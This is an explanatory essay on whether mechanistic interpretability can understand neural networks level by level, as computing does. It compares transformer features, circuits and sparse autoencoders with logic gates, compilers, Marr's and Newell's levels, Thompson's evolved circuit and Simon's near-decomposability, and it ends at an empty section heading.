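# Can mechanistic understanding of neural networks be built up in layers, as computing was?

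## What would it mean to understand a neural network level by level?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the program does well on many examples. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the program it produces. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, take in text and predict what comes next. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, an introductory page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs but not why all that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained network produces its outputs by examining its parts.

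Like a neural network, a computer does complicated things with very simple parts. Engineers manage this complexity by working at different levels of description. Each level describes the whole system in one vocabulary, such as logic gates, machine instructions or the statements of a programming language, and someone working at one level can mostly ignore those below. The question is whether researchers can combine findings about neural networks in the same way, building up from the smallest meaningful parts to the behavior of the whole model.

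The question is open in practice as well as in principle. Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher whose essays set out much of the field's programme, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that even after researchers break a very large model into understandable pieces, they still have to turn those pieces into an understanding of the whole. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted much of its effort away from explaining models completely from their components, and now gives more weight to near-term safety work and to describing models at different levels of abstraction.

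### The parts of a language model

Current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that much later interpretability work builds on. One example prediction is enough to follow the description. Suppose the text so far is "The author of the fourth Gospel was", and the model's next word is "John".

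The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept for each token position. Every later component adds its output to this total, which holds a few hundred numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. The numbers the model computes while processing a text are called activations. They differ from text to text, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

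If the model stopped here, it could predict the next token only from the present one. The best such a model can do, as Elhage and colleagues show, is to learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". After "was" that is no great help. The useful information sits at the positions of "fourth" and "Gospel", and it is the job of attention heads to bring it over. A head gives each position j, up to and including the present one, a share of attention Aᵢⱼ, and adds to the residual stream at position i the sum

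hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ M xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and M is a fixed matrix of weights that determines what the head copies and in what form. Where a head takes information from and what it does with that information are separate calculations, so researchers can study each alone.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block follows each round of attention and processes each position separately. Its hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that adds "John" both when the text calls for the author of the fourth Gospel and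 when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool.

A final matrix of weights turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "John" gets the highest score. Apart from a rescaling step, that vector is the sum of the starting vector and what each head and neuron added. Researchers can therefore ask how much any one component raised or lowered the score of "John".

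A transformer processes its input through a series of network layers, each containing an attention block and an MLP block. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Elhage and colleagues use for comparison, has 96 of them. A network layer is different from a level of description, which covers all the network layers at once. The "John" neuron is in network layer 28, which comes after layer 27, but a description of layer 28 is no more abstract than a description of layer 27.

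### Features, circuits and interventions

Engineers designed a network's heads and neurons. Researchers also look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents, usually as directions in its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across many numbers, and it can be present more or less strongly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives curves, the Golden Gate Bridge and positive sentiment as examples of features. It also points out that researchers use the word both for the property and for whatever represents it inside the network, which causes a good deal of misunderstanding. Here it means the property. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents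 more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

A circuit is a set of units and the connections among them that together carry out part of a computation. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) mentions image-recognition networks that contain detectors for a dog's snout, fur and eyes and, a little later in the network, a detector for the whole head. These detectors and the weights that connect them form a small circuit.

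The dog example also shows why observing activations is not enough. Snout, fur and eyes together predict a dog's head very well, so a simple classifier trained on the earlier stage's activations will detect dog heads even though the network has no dog head detector at that stage. An intervention, in which the researcher changes an internal activation and observes the output, gives better evidence. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of such methods, treats each component as a node in a causal graph between input and output. A component's effect is then how much some measure of the output changes when the component is altered. In the Gospel example, a researcher could set the "John" neuron to zero and record how far the score of "John" falls. A small fall would not prove that the neuron has no role, because other neurons may supply the same answer. Shone and Dunlap found that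 many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong.

### A network as a compiled program

Programmers sometimes have to work out what a program does without its source code, using only the compiled binary instructions that a processor executes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Olah compared interpretability term by term with this kind of reverse engineering.

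| Ordinary computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters (the weights) |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state, or memory | Activations |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron, or feature direction |

The argument for comparing neural networks to programs starts with the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with the size of the input. Nobody can understand a network or a program by going through every case. Programmers can still understand a program because its code is a finite description of what it does in every case. A network's parameters are a finite description too, but reading either description requires knowing what the numbers in memory represent. A weight means nothing until we know what the activations at both of its ends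 represent, just as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. Interpretability researchers therefore have to divide activations into features, as reverse engineers have to divide memory into variables before they can understand much of a program.

Olah ranks dividing a network's representation into features, which are like a program's variables, above finding its modules. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but a program whose memory can't be divided into meaningful variables would be terrifying. The weakness in this approach is the notion of a feature, which Olah admits is surprisingly hard to define. Defining features as properties that people can articulate leaves out any that people do not understand. Counting every function of the input as a feature makes an arbitrary mixture of "car" and "cat" as good a feature as "car". Olah prefers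 to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation decomposes, but concedes that this definition is fuzzier. It also assumes that such units exist.

A more serious limit of comparing a network to a compiled binary is that nothing in the table corresponds to the higher levels a reverse engineer hopes to recover above the variables, such as functions, libraries and applications. The reverse engineer has good reason to expect these levels because people wrote the source code in those terms. A trained network never had source code, so we need evidence to tell whether it has anything comparable above its features.

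In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah hoped that neural networks would turn out to have structures larger than circuits. Olah compared research on circuits to the study of tiny veins, and noted that anatomists also study larger structures such as the heart and the respiratory system. Results from image models were somewhat encouraging. Their features often come in families, such as the same detector repeated at many orientations, and the weights between families follow the same pattern. In networks whose architecture splits into separate branches, similar neurons gather in the same branch, somewhat like the way brain regions specialize in different functions. This sorting breaks down in later layers, though, and Olah wrote that superposition had made larger structures much harder to find in language models. Olah called the essay's ideas extremely speculative.

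### Marr's three levels

Neuroscientists were arguing about levels of description decades before language models existed. The best-known scheme comes from David Marr, who studied human and machine vision. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that we can't understand perception by studying only neurons, just as we can't understand flight by studying only feathers, because we also need aerodynamics.

Marr explained the scheme with a supermarket cash register. The top level concerns what the device does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Mathematically, these conditions define addition, whatever numerals the machine uses. The middle level concerns representation and algorithm. A typical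 register uses Arabic numerals, adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum exceeds nine. A binary machine would perform the same addition by different steps. The bottom level concerns the physical device that carries out the algorithm, which could be the register's transistors or a child with a pencil.

In Marr's view, the three levels constrain each other only loosely, and some facts can be explained at just one or two of them. The afterimage that follows a look at a light bulb is mainly a matter of physical mechanism. An explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, also has to mention that the drawing has two plausible three-dimensional readings. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) had listed four "nearly independent" levels rather than three, and *Competence, Computation,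 and Mechanistic Levels* objects that both brains and computers have many more levels of mechanism than Marr's scheme allows.

The word "level" is ambiguous, which complicates that objection. In biology it usually refers to parts and wholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018), for example, lists levels from atoms and molecules through cells, tissues and organs to organisms and beyond. In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue that Marr's levels are instead three analyses of the same device. For example, addition does not contain the carrying of digits the way an organ contains cells.

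When levels are defined by parts and wholes, there is no natural number of them. Williams and colleagues describe these levels as mechanisms nested within mechanisms. One explanation can treat the firing of a brain cell as a simple step, while another explains that firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. They add that no level is more truly the mechanism than any other, and that the best level to study depends on the researcher's goal.

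### From units to function

The levels in question for neural networks are four: units, circuits, algorithms and high-level function. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who apply Marr's scheme to neural networks, give the example of a language model whose function is to complete sentences grammatically. Its algorithm is to locate the subject, determine whether it is singular or plural, and choose the matching verb. The units are neurons that encode the subject's number. Between the units and the algorithm there would have to be a circuit, perhaps including attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb's position. "Units" has to be a loose term for now, because researchers disagree about what to explain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes work on single neurons, on directions that represent features and, for computation that unfolds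 over time, on trajectories through a space of possible states.

Understanding a network level by level involves two kinds of step. To go from units to circuits, a researcher groups parts into a larger whole, as an anatomist does. To go from circuits to an algorithm, and from there to a function, the researcher redescribes the same machinery without mentioning its parts, as Marr did with the cash register. The second kind of step is riskier because many algorithms can produce the same outputs. A model that always picks the right verb may be following the procedure above or relying on a large stock of memorised word patterns, and researchers cannot tell which from its correct answers on ordinary sentences.

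The claim that networks can be understood level by level could mean any of three things, each more demanding than the last. The weakest is that some true descriptions exist at each level. Even this could be false, because there might be no algorithm to describe, only an enormous collection of small statistical adjustments. Elhage and colleagues found something close to that in very small transformers with one network layer of attention heads and no MLP blocks, which amount to tables of which tokens become more likely after which others. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative and guided by the belief that a human-understandable mechanistic description exists.

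A stronger claim is that the levels are linked, so that researchers can check a statement at one level against the level below, or derive it from there. Marr asked for links "at least in principle", even where tracing them in full would be impractical, and gave the example of a gas, whose temperature and pressure nobody computes particle by particle. Olah wants circuits to be the lower level against which claims about neural networks can be checked. Mathematicians seldom reason from axioms, and programmers seldom think in machine instructions, but both can go back to them, with effort, when a claim is in doubt. The first claim can hold without this one. For example, it may be true that a model completes sentences grammatically even if nobody can point to the circuits responsible.

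The most demanding claim is that the upper levels are also self-sufficient, meaning that each predicts behaviour, with known exceptions, without reference to the level below. Self-sufficiency lets a programmer ignore transistors, but links between levels are not enough to provide it. If an algorithm describes a network correctly on half of all inputs and nobody can say which half, researchers have to go back to the circuits every time. A level can also be useful without a link to the one below, since biologists studied heredity successfully before they knew about DNA. The lower level adds knowledge of the exceptions. For example, the ideal gas law fails when the gas condenses into a liquid, and Olah points out that predicting this failure requires the finer-grained theory. Exceptions matter a great deal for the statements Olah would eventually like to make about language models, such as that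 a model will never lie, because a single unforeseen exception would make such a statement false.

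## Why can a programmer ignore transistors?

Computing has the clearest examples of levels that are connected but can each be understood on their own. A programmer who writes `total = x + y` can predict the result without knowing anything about transistors. With enough patience, an engineer can trace the same addition down to voltages on a chip. *The Knowledge Level*, by the AI pioneer Allen Newell (1981), makes both facts part of the definition of a computer level. Each level can be defined both without mentioning any other level and in terms of the level below, and the two definitions must agree.

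### One addition, from voltage to source code

Suppose x is 6 and y is 7, which are 0110 and 0111 in binary. The chip represents each binary digit, or bit, as a voltage on a wire. That voltage is never exactly right, because neighbouring wires disturb it, the chip warms up, and no two transistors are identical.

Logic gates keep these errors under control. A gate is a small group of transistors whose output is high or low depending on its inputs. A NAND gate, for example, gives a 0 when both inputs are 1, and a 1 otherwise. TTL, a family of five-volt logic chips from the 1960s, has stricter voltage limits for a gate's output than for its input.

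| Bit | Voltage a gate must put out | Voltage the next gate must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 V or less | 0.8 V or less |
| 1 | 2.4 V or more | 2.0 V or more |

If a gate outputs 2.4 volts for a 1 and interference lowers that by 0.3 volts, the next gate receives 2.1 volts, which still counts as a 1. If that gate is an inverter, it outputs 0.4 volts or less, as it would have without the interference, so the error isn't passed on. A signal can therefore pass through a hundred gates and be no worse than it was after the first. In a chain of a hundred analogue amplifiers that each lost 0.01 volts, the last output would be a full volt too low.

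This works because the gate's response curve is almost flat near the two proper voltages. If f(V) is the output for an input V, a small input error δ becomes an output error of about f′(V)·δ. Where the curve is flat, f′ is close to zero and the error shrinks, but between the two voltages the curve is steep and errors grow. A TTL gate's output isn't guaranteed for inputs between 0.8 and 2.0 volts, so designers make signals cross that range quickly and make the rest of the circuit wait until the signals settle.

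A full electrical model of one transistor can have more than 300 parameters (Serb and Prodromakis, 2019, *A system of different layers of abstraction for artificial intelligence*). Once designers have laid out a gate, they need only its truth table, which lists the output for every combination of inputs, and a file of its delays. Serb and Prodromakis stress that moving from transistors to gates removes uncertainty as well as detail. If it removed only detail, designers would have to keep going back to the transistors to explain errors.

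Gates combine into a full adder, which adds two bits a and b and a carry c from the column to the right. It produces a sum bit s and a new carry c′:

s = a ⊕ b ⊕ c

c′ = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a ⊕ b))

where ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". Nine NAND gates are enough, and a NAND gate in CMOS, today's usual technology, takes four transistors. For 0110 + 0111, the rightmost column gives 1, the next gives 0 with a carry, the third gives 1 with a carry, and the last gives 1. The result is 1101, or 13. Thirty-two such adders in a row can add 32-bit numbers with 1,152 transistors.

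The next step up is the machine instruction. On the IBM System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, the sixteen bits 0001 1010 0001 0010 make the processor add the number in register 2 to the number in register 1. A register is a small store that instructions refer to by number. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions, can turn `total = x + y` into four instructions: load x into register 1, load y into register 2, add, and store the result.

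Shannon (1938) took the step from circuits to logic before transistors existed, using relays, which are switches operated by electromagnets. Shannon gave a closed circuit the value 0 and an open one the value 1, defined negation as swapping the two, and showed that the resulting algebra obeys the postulates of symbolic logic. Engineers could then simplify a circuit on paper, but they were slow to do so. *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean* (Bullynck, 2019) found that the algebra at first fitted only a few situations, and that engineers had to combine it with other techniques and their own know-how. It became generally useful only after standard situations existed, so the logic level seems to have depended on having circuits that suited it.

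### Newell's list of levels

Newell listed the levels of a computer by what the system processes at each. The last column below adds x + y as an example.

| Level | What the system processes | The addition |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Electrons, magnetic domains | Charge moves through transistors |
| Circuit | Voltage and current | Voltages settle near one of two values |
| Logic (logic circuits) | Single bits | Full adders produce sums and carries |
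| Logic (register transfer) | Rows of bits | Two registers feed an adder, and the result goes back to one of them |
| Program, or symbol | Symbolic expressions | `total = x + y` |
| Knowledge | Knowledge | The system wants the total and knows how to get it |

Newell also drew a configuration level to one side, which describes how much data moves between processors, memories and other large units. Machine instructions and source code both belong to the program level.

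Newell himself proposed the knowledge level. A system at this level is an agent with goals, and the only law is that it selects actions it knows will lead to its goals. People already reason this way when they ask, in one of Newell's examples, "If you know that 2 + 2 = 4, why did you write 5?" The example also shows the level's weakness, because an agent that knows the sum and still writes 5 has broken that law. Newell accepted that nothing guarantees how much of a system's behaviour will fit a knowledge-level description.

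Newell's most important claim for neural networks is that each level of a computer applies only to a special class of the systems that the level below can describe. Anyone can describe any object by its mass and ignore its colour. But leaving out details is not enough to get a logic diagram from every electronic circuit, because in most possible circuits the voltages vary across the whole range and never settle into 0s and 1s. By the same reasoning, a network made of neurons does not necessarily have an algorithm.

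### What holds the levels up

Four conditions keep computers within these special classes. One is error correction, which the TTL voltages illustrate. Higher layers also correct errors. For example, some memory chips store extra bits and use them to detect and correct a flipped bit.

Another condition is a fixed interface. *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964) used "architecture" to mean a computer as the programmer sees it, as distinct from the circuits that implement it. IBM announced six models at once, with a fifty-fold range in performance and a single machine language. The same add instruction worked on all six, although their hardware differed. The smallest had 8-bit data paths, so it had to add two 32-bit numbers a piece at a time, while the largest had 64-bit paths. Five models carried out instructions with the help of a small built-in program in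 read-only storage, and the sixth used conventional circuits.

Amdahl and colleagues observed that a programmer and an engineer may each see registers and counters that for the other "are not at all real entities". This had not been true of 1950s computers. With a fixed interface, the parts of the upper level thus don't need to match the parts of the lower one. But programmers can rely on the interface only within stated limits. IBM's guarantee covered only valid programs whose logic did not depend implicitly on how long they took to run, and the manual identified which results programmers could not rely on.

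An interface is of little use if people work around it, so programmers also have to hide the details behind it. *The structure of the THE-multiprogramming system* (Dijkstra, 1968) describes an operating system built this way for a Dutch university computer. Its lowest level divided processor time among the running programs, so the number of processors no longer mattered to the levels above. The next level kept track of where information was stored, and above it the physical storage pages had, in Dijkstra's words, "lost their identity". Further levels hid the details of the operator's console and of devices such as printers.

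This arrangement made testing possible because the team could test each level thoroughly before adding the next. By the time they reached the storage level, the clock that continually interrupted the processor mattered so little that one tester forgot it existed. Dijkstra thought that if one undivided program had handled both the clock and the storage drum, there would have been too many combinations of events to test. He also argued that nobody can tell which test cases matter while treating a machine as a black box, because the answer depends on its internal structure. Someone testing a neural network has the same difficulty, and nobody designed the network's internal structure to keep the number of cases small.

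Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, proposed that each module of a program hide one design decision from the others. His example was a program that takes lines of text, rotates each line so that every word comes first in turn, and lists all the results alphabetically. With his design, if programmers later change how the program stores characters in memory, they only have to change the storage module. Most programmers would divide the program by stages (read, rotate, sort, print), and the same change would then force them to rewrite every module.

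Parnas remarks in passing that the two versions could be identical once assembled into runnable code. They differ in how people divided up the work and what they needed to know to do it. So even in ordinary software, someone trying to recover such modules from the finished program may not find them. Some of the structure that makes a program understandable may exist only in the source code and documents, which a trained network doesn't have.

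The remaining condition is that translation between levels preserves meaning. Computer scientists prove that a compiler does this with a square diagram. John McCarthy and James Painter published an early proof of this kind in 1967, for simple arithmetic expressions. For the running example, the square looks like this:

```
x = 6, y = 7     --- total = x + y --->     total = 13
     ^                                          ^
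     | read as                                  | read as
     |                                          |
memory before    --- 4 instructions --->    memory after
```

There are two ways to get from the bottom left corner to the top right. One is to read the bits in memory as values of x and y and then follow the source code. The other is to run the machine instructions and then read the bits they leave behind. If the compiler is correct, both give 13. In general, let m be a state of the machine, R(m) the source-level values it represents, p a piece of source code and C(p) its translation. The compiler is correct if

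R(run(C(p), m)) = run(p, R(m))

for every program p in the language and every state m that represents valid values. This is much stronger than checking a few sums. It also shows exactly where the exceptions are. A signed 32-bit number cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a sum beyond that wraps round to a negative number. The equation survives only if the source language defines addition to do the same or declares such sums invalid.

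If the gates correctly implement the instructions and the instructions correctly implement the source code, then the gates correctly implement the source code, and nobody has to prove that separately. Causal abstraction, a formal relation that researchers use to test descriptions of neural networks, similarly requires the description and the network to agree when someone changes the internal values.

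### Where the levels leak

Computer levels are still approximations. Newell noted that errors at lower levels can spread upwards and produce behaviour that the higher level can't explain. Two well-known security flaws work this way, and they bypass different conditions.

Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory regularly reads every bit and writes it back at full strength. This refresh corrects small errors in the charge, but an effect called Rowhammer can defeat it. Reading one row of memory over and over, very rapidly, can make the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a charge crosses the threshold between 0 and 1 before the next refresh, the refresh reads the wrong bit and writes that back at full strength, making the error permanent. Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported the effect in 2014 and found it in 110 of the 129 memory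 modules they tested. A program can thus alter data it has no permission to touch just by reading its own, and nothing in the source code or the instruction set explains how.

Spectre, an attack that researchers made public in 2018, uses hardware details hidden from the programmer to read secret data. To save time, a modern processor predicts how a test in the program will turn out and runs ahead. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and leaves the registers and memory as if it had never run ahead. But the abandoned work may have copied some data into the cache, a small fast memory, which makes that data faster to read. An attacker can make the choice of data depend on a secret, such as one character of a password, and then work out the secret by timing a series of reads. Every instruction still gives the result that the architecture specifies, but the architecture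 doesn't specify timing, which IBM's 1964 guarantee also left out.

Programmers can still ignore transistors because almost no ordinary program runs into either flaw. An attacker, however, looks for cases where the upper level gives the wrong answer.

### Do levels need a designer?

People imposed all four conditions on computers deliberately. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tried leaving them out. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at five volts for one and at zero for the other. Thompson gave it a 10 by 10 corner of a reconfigurable chip, whose cells can act as different logic gates with different connections. It had no clock and no outside components for measuring time. Each cell responds within about five billionths of a second, while the waves repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth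 of a second, and many people thought the task impossible.

A computer program evolved the circuit without a human designer. It started with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a candidate circuit. It loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played it the tones and scored the output. It then produced the next generation from the better candidates, with some recombination and random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

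To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether performance suffered, a form of intervention that interpretability researchers also use. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so anyone working from a wiring diagram would have discarded them, yet holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit's behaviour. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

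The circuit also depended on the temperature and on where it was placed. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree range that occurred during the experiment, but not outside it. When Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, it became less reliable and its score fell by about 7%, though another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Its performance also got worse on a different chip of the same type, whereas an engineer can move a conventional adder to another chip and expect it to still work.

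A later analysis got further and showed that the logic level only partly exists in this circuit, because a logic diagram is accurate for much of each cycle but leaves out what makes the circuit work. While the input is high, the gates settle within 20 billionths of a second, and the diagram describes them correctly. But when the input drops, the circuit's response depends on how long the input had been high, although no logic value stored that information. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behaviour. The timing seems to depend on some slow electrical effect in the original chip.

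Thompson explains that human designers have to break a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher and higher levels, because otherwise they couldn't do the calculations. Evolution by trial on a real chip needs none of this, and Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the evolved circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need. Serb and Prodromakis describe the trade-off more generally, saying that pushing more of the work down to lower levels saves power but makes a system more opaque and less reliable.

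Thirty-two cells are very few, though, and there is a well-known argument that large systems are different. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) illustrates it with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have a thousand parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of them into a larger assembly, and joins ten of the larger assemblies into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus finishes only about 44 watches in every million attempts, while Hora completes nine assemblies out of ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long per watch. The true figure is nearer two thousand, because Simon counted five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts and most take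 ten, but the argument holds either way. Simon concludes that complex systems evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms, so those we find in nature should mostly be hierarchies.

Simon adds that such hierarchies tend to be "nearly decomposable", meaning that parts interact strongly within a subsystem and weakly between subsystems. Imagine a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The temperature Tᵢ of cubicle i changes at a rate

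dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where rᵢⱼ is large for adjoining cubicles in the same room, small for cubicles on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. After a few hours each room has an even temperature, though the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the whole building will settle over the following days. Here is a higher level that nobody designed.

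Simon's argument carries over only partly to trained networks. Near-decomposability hides some details, since only a summary of each room affects the others, but it does not supply an exact interface or a translation that preserves meaning in every case. The watchmaker argument also depends on parts that are stable by themselves. Thompson's search did need intermediate steps, and earlier attempts failed when the score recorded only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold. But those steps were whole circuits that did the job slightly better, and they didn't have to contain any reusable assemblies. Training a neural network is more like Thompson's search than Hora's workshop, because it adjusts all the weights together to improve the final output. Training may still produce separable parts, but Simon's argument gives only a weak reason to expect them.

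Simon also suggested that people may largely fail to notice or understand important systems that are complex but not hierarchical, if such systems exist. Hierarchies may therefore seem common partly because they are easier for us to recognize. Simon thought evolution explained at least half of the pattern, but he left open what explains the rest.

### Levels chosen and levels found

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quotes a favourite saying of Olah's, that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. People choose conditions such as the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, but they do not choose the mechanisms that develop, and nothing in the process favours mechanisms that humans can understand.

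Unlike Thompson's circuit, a neural network normally runs on a conventional digital computer, so training can't make use of stray coupling between wires, and the underlying arithmetic is reliable. The conditions hold up to the level of the program that multiplies the weights and activations. Above that level, researchers can't assume any of them. A computation may run through neurons that nobody would think to group together, just as Thompson's circuit depended on cells that looked disconnected.

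An engineer can change transistors that don't behave like a gate, but a researcher whose description doesn't fit a trained network usually has to change the description, and may not know whether a better one exists. A poor choice of parts can cause the mismatch. Serb and Prodromakis advise keeping the boundaries of higher levels in line with those of lower ones, so that a processor's 32-bit arithmetic unit, for example, isn't split into 7-bit and 25-bit pieces. This is easy in a computer, because the design specifies the boundaries. They ask how researchers studying the brain can be sure they aren't explaining its functions "in units of 1.5 gates".

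## Is there a bottom level of meaningful units?

Single neurons are the natural candidates for a neural network's basic units, because an MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately. This distinguishes a neuron from an arbitrary mixture of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of coordinates distinguished in this way a privileged basis. The residual stream lacks one, at least in theory. An engineer could rotate its coordinates and adjust every matrix that writes to it or reads from it without changing the model's outputs. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

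Researchers gave up on neurons as the basic units because so many of them seemed to make no sense. The most famous was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14 for how well a human rater could explain them, and the median neuron got 0. Cammarata, who started an automated project at OpenAI, recalls that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable that year by its most generous measure (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, October 2026). Shone and Dunlap say researchers also moved away from neurons because representations appeared to change from one network layer to the next and because recalling a single fact appeared to involve many neurons.

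### Five features in two dimensions

One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that features share neurons as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them.

Suppose the five directions, d₁ to d₅, point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The network stores the features' values x₁ to x₅ as the vector a = x₁d₁ + … + x₅d₅, which has only two coordinates. To read feature j back, it takes the dot product

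dⱼ · a = xⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ xᵢ cos θᵢⱼ

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between directions i and j. The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Neighbouring directions interfere by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and directions further apart by cos 144° ≈ −0.81.

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
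| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, the network can clean up the readings by subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero. That leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others, and multiplying by 1.45 restores the original value. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the same procedure removes both of them and leaves feature 2, which isn't present.

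Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. If each of the five is independently present on 10% of inputs, two or more occur together on about 8% of inputs. If each is present on 1%, that falls to about one input in a thousand. Accordingly, when features were nearly always present, the trained networks represented only the two most important, at right angles. When features were absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five in the pentagon.

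In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may therefore be a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

The pentagon also produces polysemantic neurons. If the two coordinates are neurons, the horizontal one responds to all five features and the vertical one to four. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have only as many features as neurons, all at right angles to each other, without the features lining up with individual neurons. For example, if two features lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond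 to both features. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results carried over to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, researchers have to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to do so from a large collection of the first network's activations. Given an activation vector x, it computes a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from them:

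f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, b and c are learned offsets, and the vectors dᵢ, each of length one, are the directions that the autoencoder proposes as features. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

as small as possible on average. The left term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The right term penalises using many features, or using them strongly, and λ sets the balance between the two. Later versions often drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest feature activations. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary, and they choose its size.

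On the pentagon data, an autoencoder with five features could recover all five directions even though x has only two coordinates. When features 1 and 3 are active together, it would still represent them as a weak feature 2, because d₁ + d₃ equals 0.62 × d₂ and one weak feature incurs a smaller penalty than two strong ones. The larger limitation is that the formula doesn't include what the network does with x, so a direction can help to summarise the activations without playing any part in the network's computation.

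The early results were impressive. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median learned feature scored 12 on the scale where the median neuron scored 0. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers held it at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in response to almost anything. Transcoders apply the same idea to computation. They predict an MLP block's output from its input through a few learned features, and researchers use them to draw attribution graphs.

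### What goes wrong as dictionaries grow

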